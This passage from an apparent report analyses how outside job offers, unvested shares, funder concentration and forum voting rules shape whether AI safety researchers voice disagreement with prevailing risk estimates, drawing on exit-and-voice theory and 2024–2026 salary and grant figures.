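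Schoppa combines the two kinds of influence into a lopsided U-shaped curve. People have influence when leaving is very easy, lose it quickly as leaving becomes harder, and regain it as leaving becomes nearly impossible. In the wide middle, they can't threaten to leave and aren't desperate enough to organise. A family that could just about afford a private school may skip the campaign to improve the state school, while officials can see that most families like it will never pay the fees. Such people stay and put up with things. The dip would disappear if everyone had to either leave or complain, because any fall in one would mean a rise in the other.

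Schoppa argues for the curve rather than estimating it from data, and he calls for experiments and observational studies to test it. He had reported a similar U-shaped curve in 2006 for policy reform in Japan. Pfaff and Kim's curve for East Germany is an inverted U, with most protest at moderate levels of emigration, but Gehlbach notes that protest is not the same as influence, so both curves could be right. The airline study supports Schoppa in part, since complaints rose with an airline's dominance. But Gans and colleagues expect silence under a monopoly, where Schoppa expects an uproar, because they have in mind a single customer whom the monopolist can ignore rather than the crowd he is thinking of.

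The Swedish workers are harder for Schoppa to explain. They could leave for America, but the passage was costly. On his account they should have stayed quiet, because leaving was neither easy nor impossible, yet they organised more where more people had left. Schoppa has shown that easy exit is not the only source of influence, but it is still unclear whether people stay quiet across a wide range of cases between the two extremes.

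### What carries over to researchers

Passengers and airlines agree that a flight leaving two hours late is bad. The Leipzig crowds disagreed about whether to stay or leave, but they agreed that the government was failing them. AI safety researchers who object to a typical estimate of 10% don't agree on what is wrong with it, because some think the right figure is 1% and others think it is 80%.

Disagreement in two directions matters most for Schoppa's and Pfaff's accounts of how protest grows, in which each new protester makes it safer for the next to join. An outspoken colleague who puts the risk at 80% does nothing to reassure someone who puts it at 1%, and may make her more nervous about speaking. Each camp would have to reach its own tipping point, and a small camp may never do so.

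The airline study would be almost impossible to repeat for AI risk estimates. Gans and colleagues could check flights against a timetable, so they could tell when service had got worse without asking the people who were complaining. No equivalent exists for the chance of catastrophe, so a burst of critical forum posts after the usual estimate rose would not show whether the rise was a mistake.

The idea of exit as insurance should carry over better, since it does not require anyone to agree about the risk. A researcher with a good offer elsewhere has less to lose by annoying her colleagues, whether she argues that the risk is higher or lower than they think. The effect of replies may carry over too, though the evidence for it is only a correlation. People who get a serious answer to one objection, even an unfavourable one, have more reason to raise another.

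The most alarmed researchers are in the same position on Schoppa's curve as Medina's townspeople, because they can't escape the danger by changing jobs. Researchers who think the danger is small are more likely to be in the middle of the curve, where people speak up less. They will probably leave if other work is attractive, but may stay and say nothing if it is merely tolerable.

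## How cheap it is to leave: the job market

How attractive a dissenter finds other work depends a good deal on her skills. Pay is the part of her outside option that other people can check, because employers advertise it. Advertised pay in 2026 differs widely, even among people who might work in the same office and share a distrust of the usual risk estimates.

### Four people and their alternatives

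A machine learning engineer at a non-profit has the easiest exit. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000 in 2024. In March 2026 its *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement listed a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional researchers. By August its advertisement for a similar post, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, listed $286,000 to $503,000.

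Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that in August Anthropic was offering staff software engineers, a senior grade, a base salary of $320,000 to $405,000. On salary alone, the METR engineer might gain nothing by moving there. But she could move quickly, because training and debugging a large model is much the same work whether the aim is to measure its dangers or to sell it. Anthropic had more than 60 openings in AI research and engineering, and Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were competing for the same people. That competition has presumably raised METR's pay too, so she benefits from being able to leave even if she stays.

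For a theorist who lives on grants, funding can be small or short-term. One fund supports work on corrigibility, the problem of designing AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers, paid $5,000 a month in autumn 2026, plus housing, meals and travel, but only for ten weeks.

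Almost any software job would pay him more, but by leaving he would lose the value of his expertise. Economists distinguish general skills, which many employers will pay for, from specific skills, which only a few will. Five years spent on arguments about corrigibility may be worth a lot to a dozen research groups and very little to a bank. Outside the field he would start again as a junior, competing with people who had spent those years writing software. A university might value his reasoning more, but the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. If he doubts the usual arguments for catastrophe, he would also give up the work that makes his doubts worth taking seriously.

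The pay figures for policy and operations staff are less complete. Manifund lists a product manager's job at $100,000 to $150,000 and two engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000, all at the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large AI safety donor. Senior operations staff can earn much more than the product manager, and METR's *Head of People* post paid $275,000 to $315,000 in 2024. But such jobs are scarce. At the start of November 2026, Coefficient Giving and three other large funders listed no open roles, while the OpenAI Foundation listed 15. An operations worker could run payroll for a hospital instead, so she can leave the field easily, though perhaps for less money. A policy specialist who knows how a law might restrict dangerous models has fewer options, and some of the most likely employers are the AI companies the law would regulate.

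A safety researcher at an AI company has the same skills as the engineer and could probably earn as much at METR, but she would have to give up some of her shares to leave.

| Person | Likely alternative | What leaving mainly costs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at a non-profit | AI company, at $320,000–405,000 plus shares | Colleagues and a sense of purpose |
| Theorist on grants | Junior software job or a PhD | Years of specialised knowledge |
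| Operations worker | Similar job in another sector | Possibly some salary |
| Policy specialist | AI company or government | Expertise, or independence |
| Safety researcher with shares | Non-profit, at up to about $500,000 | Unvested shares, possibly worth millions |

### Shares that have not vested

By November 2026 Anthropic's staff were costing it more than $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). That is over $1.2 million a year, about three times the top of the salary range for staff engineers, so much of it is probably shares. The figure is an average and can be inflated by a rising share price, but it gives some idea of what a non-profit would have to match.

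Technology companies usually hand over shares in instalments over several years, which they call vesting. Employees who resign generally keep the shares that have vested and lose the rest. A hypothetical researcher with 40,000 shares due to vest over the next two years would give up about $3.3 million at $82 a share. If a non-profit paid her $100,000 a year more, she would gain $200,000 over the same period, so she would lose money by moving unless the share price fell below $5. Gehlbach would call this an exit tax, and her managers know exactly how large it is.

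The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 reduced the financial penalty for leaving, but most of it remained. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, at $83. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that trading opened at $111.50 and that the price had dropped to $88.30 by 20 November. Four days later it closed at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The hypothetical researcher's unvested shares would have lost about $1.2 million in value in a week, but she would still be unwise to leave for the money. With 13.4 billion shares outstanding, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, up from the June valuation of $965 billion reported in Garfinkle's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026), though part of the increase came from issuing new shares. Employees who had counted on the $2 trillion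 valuation that Fore reported as Anthropic's target had more reason to be disappointed.

Going public probably matters more than the fall in price, because it lets employees turn vested shares into cash. On the first day of trading, directors, officers, and current and former employees and consultants could sell a combined total of up to 315 million Anthropic shares, and more batches can be sold between 15 December and 2 February. Former employees were included, so people who resign can still sell the shares they own.

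OpenAI's staff could sell even earlier. In October 2025 about 600 of them sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026) on the Chinese business site 36氪 (36Kr). About 75 reached the individual limit of $30 million, and the others averaged $8.3 million. Someone with $8 million has a very good outside option, which includes not working at all. But employees could sell only shares they had held for two years, which excluded newer staff. A veteran of a safety team might therefore be able to resign in protest without worrying much about money, while a colleague on the same team who joined last year stood to lose millions.

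Shares may also retain some dissenters better than others. In spring 2026 Anthropic's employees offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic completes its 2026 tender offer* (2026). Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggested that many of them thought the company was worth more than its valuation. A researcher who expects AI to transform the economy will value unvested shares highly, even if AI also frightens him. A researcher whose risk estimate is low because he expects slow progress should value them less and find it easier to leave. This is an inference, and it doesn't apply to researchers who expect to die before their shares vest, since the shares are worth little to them.

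Anthropic's leaders seem to worry about how the money affects people's motives. Fore reports that interviewers ask job candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that they had answered honestly, "I would not be happy".

### Changing employer without leaving the field

Many of the easy job moves are between employers in the same field. Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays outside researchers to work on safety projects, and over 40% of its first group later joined the company full-time. A researcher who moves there from a non-profit changes employers but may do similar work and see the same friends. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers at a leading AI company or in their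 own office.

The best public evidence on where people go is Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which examined 647 profiles from nine AI safety and governance fellowships. Clay judged that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. Replying to a question about the post, he estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security.

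These figures probably overstate how many people stay in the field. Clay decided by eye who counted as working in AI safety. He included people still on fellowships, and he could find only those who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which people who had left the field might not do. Some jobs are also hard to classify. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one person who reported working on AI capabilities described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, so this person was arguably both inside and outside the field.

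Moving to a company can still change what a researcher says in public. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Researchers wondered why they should start work that the company might not let them publish. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than discussion of its downsides. If other companies do the same, joining a company quietens people with high risk estimates more than people with low ones.

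The evidence for this is anonymous testimony about one company, and some employees have been outspoken. Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, talked publicly about the risk of extinction while the company was preparing to sell shares, according to The State of AI, a small news site. He seems to have been franker than his employer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote that the company's filing for investors played down the danger. In July 2026 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a joint appeal for the United States to control the pace of AI development, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). Hubinger is senior and would be hard to replace, and the people who signed the appeal acted as a group, but a new recruit with an unusual estimate has neither advantage.

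Anthropic also gives its staff a formal voice. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that pays nothing but carries votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the company's directors. Those votes might one day affect whether Anthropic releases a model, but they are no use to an employee who thinks his colleagues' risk estimates are ten times too high.

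### Bolder or just busier

A good outside offer could make a dissenter either more or less likely to speak up. It protects her from the consequences, as emigration may have done for Swedish workers. But it also makes arguing a poor use of her time, since she could be doing well-paid work among people who don't care what she thinks about extinction.

Which effect is stronger may depend on how much work the objection takes. Suppose, using invented figures, that objecting brings a 10% chance of losing one's job. An engineer earning $400,000 a year would need a month to find an equivalent post, while a theorist earning $60,000 would need two years to rebuild his income in another line of work. If each values their time at their hourly pay, based on a 2,000-hour year, the expected costs of objecting are roughly as follows.

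| | Ten-hour forum post | Hundred-hour critique |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $5,300 | $23,300 |
| Theorist | $12,300 | $15,000 |

The engineer has less to lose than the theorist from a quick objection, but more to lose from a long one. On these figures, if the job market for engineers improved, they would make more short, blunt objections and write fewer of the detailed critiques that colleagues could check. The calculation probably overstates the value of the engineer's time, because she may enjoy arguing about AI at the weekend. A long critique might count as part of the theorist's job.

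The company researcher has $3.3 million in unvested shares. At the same 10% risk, her expected loss from objecting at all is $330,000, so the hours she spends on the objection hardly matter. The risk may be far lower at a company that tolerates dissent, but even at 1% her expected loss is $33,000, more than either of the others faces for a hundred-hour critique.

### What records of departures would have to include

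To find out which effect is stronger, someone would need to follow the same people before and after their job prospects changed. The records would have to include each person's risk estimate, what they told colleagues and the public, which offers they received and where they went. If offers make people bolder, those who receive one and stay should object more than before. If offers mainly make arguing seem a waste of time, more people should leave, and those who stay should object no more than before.

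No public dataset seems to come close. Clay's dataset has no information on risk estimates or reasons for leaving, and he lists the share of alumni still in the field after one, two or three years as an open question. In 2025, MATS surveyed 123 alumni about their employers, funding and publications. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and people who left because they think the field is wrong about AI have little reason to respond.

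Company records could be much more useful, because the rules on selling shares have created something close to an experiment. In October 2025 OpenAI employees could sell only shares they had held for at least two years, so some missed the cutoff by a few weeks. They presumably had similar views about AI to colleagues who had just met it. If one group later objected or resigned more often, the money would be a likely explanation. Karadja and Prawitz used frost in a similar way to isolate the effect of emigration. Anthropic could compare resignations and objections before and after each date on which its employees become free to sell. Only the companies can match share sales to resignations and internal objections, and neither appears to have published such an analysis.

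## How funding affects the cost of disagreeing

A safety researcher at an AI company who criticises her colleagues' risk estimates mainly has to worry about her employer. A researcher who works at a non-profit or lives on grants also has to consider her funders. If she thinks an objection might lose her the next grant, her cost of voice rises. The increase depends on how many other funders might pay for the same work and on what she thinks they want to hear.

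### One large funder and twelve smaller ones

Manifund, which runs a platform for funding AI safety projects, keeps a public table of the field's main funders. The November 2026 version lists 13.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | No, but has some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No |
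| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | No |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M | Yes |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

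Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed funding in 2025 and expects to supply about 54% in 2026. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each funder's share. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. On these figures, that number rises from about 1.8 in 2025 to 3.0 in 2026.

The shares are rough. Manifund warns that it may count some money twice, as when Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, and if only half of it went to AI, Coefficient's share would be 37%. The same problem affects the 2025 figure less. That figure includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and without that money the share would be 67%. Other errors could make Coefficient's share too low.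 Its public list of grants omits some large ones, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate. If the foundation gave nothing this year, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

The table also omits what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and most of what governments spend. These omissions matter a lot for describing the whole field, but less for a grant-funded theorist, who can't draw on a company's safety budget without going to work there.

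Counting funders also overstates how independent they are. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named only one funder, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, when applications opened for its 2026 round. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient's grants, joined later. According to Manifund, he is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the evaluators recommended. He is also contributing to the first round of Lightcone Commons, tentatively about $5 million. Adding these sums to Coefficient's raises the 2026 share only from 54% to 56%. But a researcher who went to the Survival and Flourishing Fund after Coefficient turned her down would have found the same donor paying for nearly half the round, although different people would have evaluated her proposal.

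### How dependence can silence people without a threat

Suppose a researcher has a grant worth G. She believes that criticising her funder's view of AI risk would raise her chance of losing the grant by d, and that she would have a chance r of replacing it elsewhere. Her expected loss from speaking is d(1 − r)G. With invented figures of $80,000 for G, 5 percentage points for d and 30% for r, she expects to lose $2,800. If more funders appeared and r rose to 80%, she would expect to lose $800.

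The d in this formula is what she believes. A funder who would willingly keep paying his critics still discourages her from disagreeing if she thinks he might stop, and he may never find out that he has done so.

Finding another funder is harder than the length of the table suggests. Funders that take general applications account for only $142 million, or about 8%, of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient accepts applications for particular programmes but usually finds grantees through its own research. Macroscopic does not reply to most proposals, and Astralis does not take unsolicited requests. To get most of the money, a researcher has to get a grantmaker's attention, which often means knowing people the grantmaker trusts. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum described grantmakers and AI safety researchers in Berkeley going to the same parties and working in the same offices.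 In a circle that small, a researcher with an unpopular estimate could reasonably worry about the opinions of people who don't decide on her grant, because a grantmaker might ask them about her.

A second funder may not add much to a project's budget, even if it approves a grant. An anonymous grantee reported that their project was discussing funding with Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, when it received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy then approved the lower of two budgets, minus the $200,000. The person who posted this story at first wrote that Open Philanthropy had broken a promise, but later corrected that. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff agreed that it was generally bad to reduce an agreed grant by the full amount that another funder offered. Neel Nanda, who has led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had experienced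 something similar and thought it extremely reasonable, because he had no use for extra money. Grantees have less reason to look for other funders if their largest funder deducts what the others give.

Researchers also have to guess what funders think of them. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, wrote in late 2024 that most guesses he had heard about why it turned people down were wrong. It rejected most proposals, often because another funder suited them better. That is reassuring about the funder's motives, but it also suggests that many applicants had assumed other reasons. One forum user who tallied his attempts to contact Open Philanthropy's staff had received replies to 22 of 42. That is a good rate for a busy grantmaker, but a researcher who had just published something critical might take the lack of a reply as a sign of disapproval.

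The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round shows how such guesses can go wrong. Its organisers invited nine outside organisations to give opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. According to Manifund, early messages wrongly described this panel as able to approve or veto grants, although its advice was not binding. Only four of the nine organisations are publicly named. A researcher who had criticised a prominent safety group might have concluded from those messages that the group could now block her funding.

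Part of the same fund has the opposite effect. Around 40 people can each approve faster grants from budgets of about $400,000 to $500,000, so an applicant needs to persuade only one of them. If each had an independent 5% chance of liking an unusual proposal, at least one would like it 87% of the time. The 5% is invented, and people chosen by the same fund probably agree too often for their judgements to be independent. Even so, letting many people approve grants separately can make dissent less risky when the money comes from very few sources.

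### Good Ventures leaves some causes

In 2024 Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, would stop funding a handful of causes that had received less than 5% of its annual grants. It also did not plan to fund new causes in the near term, including research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. Forum users said it was also leaving work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Berger apologised to the affected grantees and wrote that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

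Moskovitz told critics in the comments that money was not his only limit. He said that each unusual grant also used up energy, attention and political influence, and that people held him responsible for grants he did not believe in. One commenter suggested that he could give a large endowment to an independent grantmaker and let it take the blame. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his staff had persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway. San Franciscans already associated him with Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he had not voted for, because a group he had funded for unrelated work in 2019 later supported Boudin.

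He also declined to explain particular decisions because he thought forum users would use any details to attack him. "So I'll choose to be less legible instead", he wrote. This may well have spared him some arguments, but grantees had to work out for themselves which subjects were safe.

The most direct evidence that this discouraged people comes from an exchange between Moskovitz and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong. After Habryka described how people at Open Philanthropy felt, Moskovitz accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. Donors rarely admit this in public, but Moskovitz was relying on Habryka's impression, and neither man had surveyed anyone.

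None of the causes that Good Ventures stopped funding was a position on how likely AI is to cause catastrophe. Moskovitz said he worried that the subject of digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines out of *The Terminator*. That worry was about how the public sees AI risk, so a researcher who put the risk at 1% had no particular reason to feel targeted. She might still have concluded that the donor had limited patience for awkward subjects, and kept her estimate to herself. Good Ventures later relaxed some of these limits, and an update dated October 2025 said it was again open to work on digital minds and to a wider range of AI policy work on the political right.

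### Habryka and Muehlhauser disagree

Habryka thought the announcement understated what had happened. He described the new policy as a blacklist of loosely defined associations, under which an organisation with the wrong connections could lose funding for all its work. Moskovitz conceded that they had needed to define the exclusions broadly for practical reasons.

Later in 2024, Habryka went further, saying he could hardly think of anyone who had shaped the field and could still get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they thought most important. He thought the funder wanted people who would not say controversial things in public or turn against it politically. He warned that he was partly speculating about other people's motives.

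Habryka's list of people the funder would not fund included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued against Yudkowsky's predictions of doom for years. If Habryka was right about both, their risk estimates can't have been the common reason, and an aversion to controversial people would better explain the funder's decisions.

Habryka also had a stake in the argument, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong. He guessed, with some uncertainty, that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money either. But in September 2026 Coefficient named Redwood as the recipient of more than $70 million over two years. The funder may have changed its mind in between, but it had not ruled Redwood out permanently.

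Muehlhauser gave a very different account at the end of 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's grantees disagreed with one another very often and sometimes campaigned for nearly opposite policies. Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. He thought staff at the organisations it funded criticised AI companies too rarely.

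The remark about people who doubt the risk is the best evidence on either side because it concerns risk estimates rather than manners or politics. It shows that a researcher with a very low estimate can get a grant. Muehlhauser did not say how many of the hundreds had such estimates, or whether applicants who had published theirs did worse than those who hadn't. Even a fairly intolerant funder could point to some sceptics it had paid. Grants to research groups such as Epoch AI, whose staff disagree about the dangers, are inconclusive for the same reason.

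He was also speaking for his own employer, and some of his evidence needed correction. When readers doubted that grantees often criticised AI companies, he posted a list of examples a colleague had compiled. The list included two journalists from *Future Perfect*, a section of the news site Vox, which Open Philanthropy had never funded. He acknowledged the mistake when Habryka pointed it out.

Habryka and Muehlhauser partly agreed about the role of party politics. Habryka had heard that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser called this far from the truth, but confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of conservative AI policy advocacy. He said that he regularly recommended such work to other donors and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Habryka replied that the other donors turned down most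 of what he sent them. In 2024, a conservative campaigner with an ordinary risk estimate may therefore have found it harder to get funding from the largest donor than a liberal academic who thought the risk was tiny.

Moskovitz's later treatment of Habryka also counts against the idea that he punishes critics. Habryka had publicly told him that the overall effect of his giving was quite bad for the world. Moskovitz replied that he hoped Habryka would keep talking to Open Philanthropy's staff, many of whom agreed with Habryka. Two years later Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, and Moskovitz is among its funders. Lightcone generally charges a 3% fee on top of the grants, so Habryka's organisation now earns something from Moskovitz's donations. However, Habryka is well known and had other supporters, so a junior researcher could not count on the same treatment.

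### Complaints that the funder is too calm

Some dissenters rate the risk higher than their funder does. Another commenter in the same discussions, who described himself as more tolerant of political caution than Habryka, wrote that Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several attempts to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy believed the people involved were too inexperienced and might do harm. He thought this was a bad judgment, but added that the blocking had become less severe over time.

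He also accused Open Philanthropy of trusting AI companies too much, and therefore steering talented people towards testing AI models and towards the companies' voluntary safety policies. He wrote that people who depended on Open Philanthropy were expected to check with others before acting, and heard much more criticism for doing something than for doing nothing. He doubted that anyone deeply embedded in its circle would have produced the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, which compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

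This complaint bears more directly on risk estimates than anything in the Good Ventures episode. The commenter suspected that the funder's staff saw many ways AI could turn out and wanted thoughtful people working on the problem, whereas he saw superintelligence approaching and thought people urgently needed to know. Someone who expects takeover within three years will regard a request to wait for a better spokesman as dangerous, while someone who puts the risk at 5% over several decades may find it sensible. A funder could therefore discourage people with high estimates while believing it was only giving tactical advice.

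However, he is only one witness, and he gave no names or dates for the blocked projects. He also said that some of the caution may have stopped people from causing harm. Muehlhauser, too, makes his employer sound less calm than this. He wrote that AI companies were creating enormous risks to humanity, and that his organisation had directed money to groups proposing rules that nearly all the leading companies opposed.

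The moderate leader in Banerjee and Somanathan's model hears from both sides only if both are free to speak. If people with high estimates take fewer chances because the largest funder is less worried than they are, and people with low estimates suspect that the funder considers their work pointless, the funder will hear mostly from people who already agree with it.

### A withdrawn recommendation

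On 3 October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, three days after announcing the grant. Manifund quoted SFF as saying it had since learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Its funders would not pay the rest of the money, though Wentworth had already received an earlier grant.

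This is the clearest recent case of a researcher in the field losing money over what he said. It is poor evidence about how funders treat risk estimates, because Manifund does not report what the statements were and the fund's quoted explanation does not mention AI risk. Readers who had seen the statements could judge whether their own opinions might lose them funding. For other readers, the episode mainly confirmed that a funder may consider a researcher's public remarks as well as his research.

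The organisation that runs the fund's grant rounds has also set limits on tone. It does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. Manifund reports this separately and does not connect it with Wentworth. A calm speaker can say that extinction is nearly certain without breaking these limits, but people who believe this will find the limits harder to keep to than people who think the danger is slight, and may state lower estimates to be safe.

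### New funders in 2026

Much of the fall in Coefficient's share comes from funders that are new or have suddenly grown. The largest is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It has three publicly named staff working on what it calls AI resilience, has no application route for AI safety work and, by 1 November, had not published a list of its grants in the area. Its money makes the field less dependent on Moskovitz, but recipients might hesitate to say that OpenAI is likely to cause a catastrophe or that its technology is overrated.

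Astralis tries to avoid that problem by pooling money from well over a dozen donors and accepting none from major AI companies or their employees. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund that takes applications from individuals at any career stage and aims to give a first response within 21 days. Coefficient now gives away the shares it acquires by investing in AI and biosecurity companies, by default to a malaria charity. Coefficient says this keeps its policy grants independent of any financial interest in those companies.

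The changes matter more to individuals than the sums suggest. The Long-Term Future Fund, a small-grants fund within effective altruism, used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, but made 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. According to *Closing the LTFF*, a quarter of its remaining money was to go to a new Transformative AI Fund, and most of the rest was to be distributed through Lightcone Commons. BlueDot has made 95 grants to people changing careers, averaging about $59,000. It decides on these in 12 days on average, and on smaller grants in five. A researcher who has annoyed one funder can therefore find out quickly whether another will fund her. But BlueDot took over part of its programme from Coefficient, along with a grant to pay for it, so it is more independent in its decisions than in its funding.

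More donors are on their way. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied AI safety's future funding to AI companies' stock market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* also expects a lot of new money from people selling shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. There should be many of these donors, and they should be hard to coordinate, which would raise r. But their opinions may vary less than their number suggests, because people who think building powerful AI is indefensible mostly never took the jobs that came with the shares, and people who expect the technology to disappoint had less reason to keep their shares.

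The other new money also seems more useful to dissenters with high estimates than to those with low ones. Lightcone Commons has Yudkowsky and Nate Soares among its 15 evaluators. Soares also evaluated grants for Tallinn in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Someone who thinks the field is far too relaxed can now apply to several funders where influential people share her view. No funder in the table appears to hold the opposite view.

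Someone who thinks the risk is very small may do best applying to Coefficient for funding, despite its size. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, so if she convinced it, it could spend more on malaria or scientific research instead. A fund devoted to AI risk would have to reconsider whether it should exist. She would still be an awkward applicant at Coefficient. Project Tailwind, its September 2026 call for new organisations, offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million for work on catastrophic risks from AI, and automatically filters out unrelated proposals. An institute set up to argue that the risk is about 1% would be related, but a grantmaker would have to decide whether showing that a danger is small counts as working on it.

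## How forums treat criticism

A researcher who can't get a grant to argue that the risk is about 1% can still make the argument on a forum. Three linked websites host much of the field's public debate. LessWrong accepts anyone its moderators approve. Its team also runs the Alignment Forum, which launched in 2018 for alignment research. A small group of members decides most of what appears there. The Effective Altruism Forum covers every cause the movement supports and uses much of the same software as LessWrong.

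### Votes, limits and membership

Readers on these sites vote posts and comments up or down. Authors collect the points as karma, and their own votes count for more as their karma grows. On LessWrong, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from someone with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which takes a longer click, is worth one point from a newcomer, six from someone with 1,000 karma, ten at 25,000 and sixteen at 500,000, according to *Vote Strength*. If 12 newcomers give a sceptical comment an ordinary upvote and two veterans with 25,000 karma strongly downvote it, the votes add up to −8, though six out of seven voters upvoted it.

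Weighted votes stop a rush of new users from overwhelming a site's culture. They also give the most influence to people whom that culture has already rewarded. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one user thought the gap between a newcomer's strong upvote, worth 2 points, and a veteran's, worth 8, was too wide. Another replied that weighting helped keep moderation sustainable, and that they usually agreed with the result when a post's score fell below zero.

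Comments have a separate agreement vote, so readers can upvote a useful comment while disagreeing with it. Some users have asked for the same on posts, where a single vote had to express both how useful a post was and whether the reader agreed with it.

Low scores can restrict how often a user may post. In *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, a moderator set out the forum's rules as of January 2025. Anyone with negative total karma could write only one comment a day and one post a fortnight. More established users could also be limited to one comment a day if their last 20 contributions added up to −5 and at least four people had downvoted them. Agreement votes did not count. The EA Forum later adopted the same limits.

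The requirement for several downvoters was meant to stop one opponent from silencing someone, but the moderator conceded it worked badly. People who comment a lot pick up a few downvoters anyway, so a single strong downvote can push them over the threshold. One user had to wait a week to post a complaint about the system. A member of LessWrong's team thought very few people were affected, but added that rare penalties could still discourage others in ways nobody had measured.

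The Alignment Forum is more selective. According to its guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, about 50 to 100 members could post without review in 2021, and each could promote other people's work from LessWrong. Candidates could join only if several members were excited about their work, even if they worked on alignment professionally. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher whom the forum had turned down described being unable to answer comments on a post they had co-written. The forum's team replied that members were more like curators than authors, so it invited only people it trusted who had a long record of good alignment work. People whose posts are promoted can now answer comments on them. But to become a member, a critic who thinks most alignment research addresses a tiny risk would still need people doing that research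 to admire their work.

### What happens to a sceptical post

A junior researcher who puts the risk at 1% first has to spend time learning the standard arguments, which LessWrong's moderators expect her to know. They set particularly high standards for newcomers who write about AI. They check a new user's first submission and may reject it, as the draft *New User's Guide to LessWrong* warned. Trying hard does not protect her, according to the moderators' comments in *What's with all the bans recently?*. The moderators do publish what they reject so that others can catch moderation mistakes, as they explained in *Rejected Content Section*.

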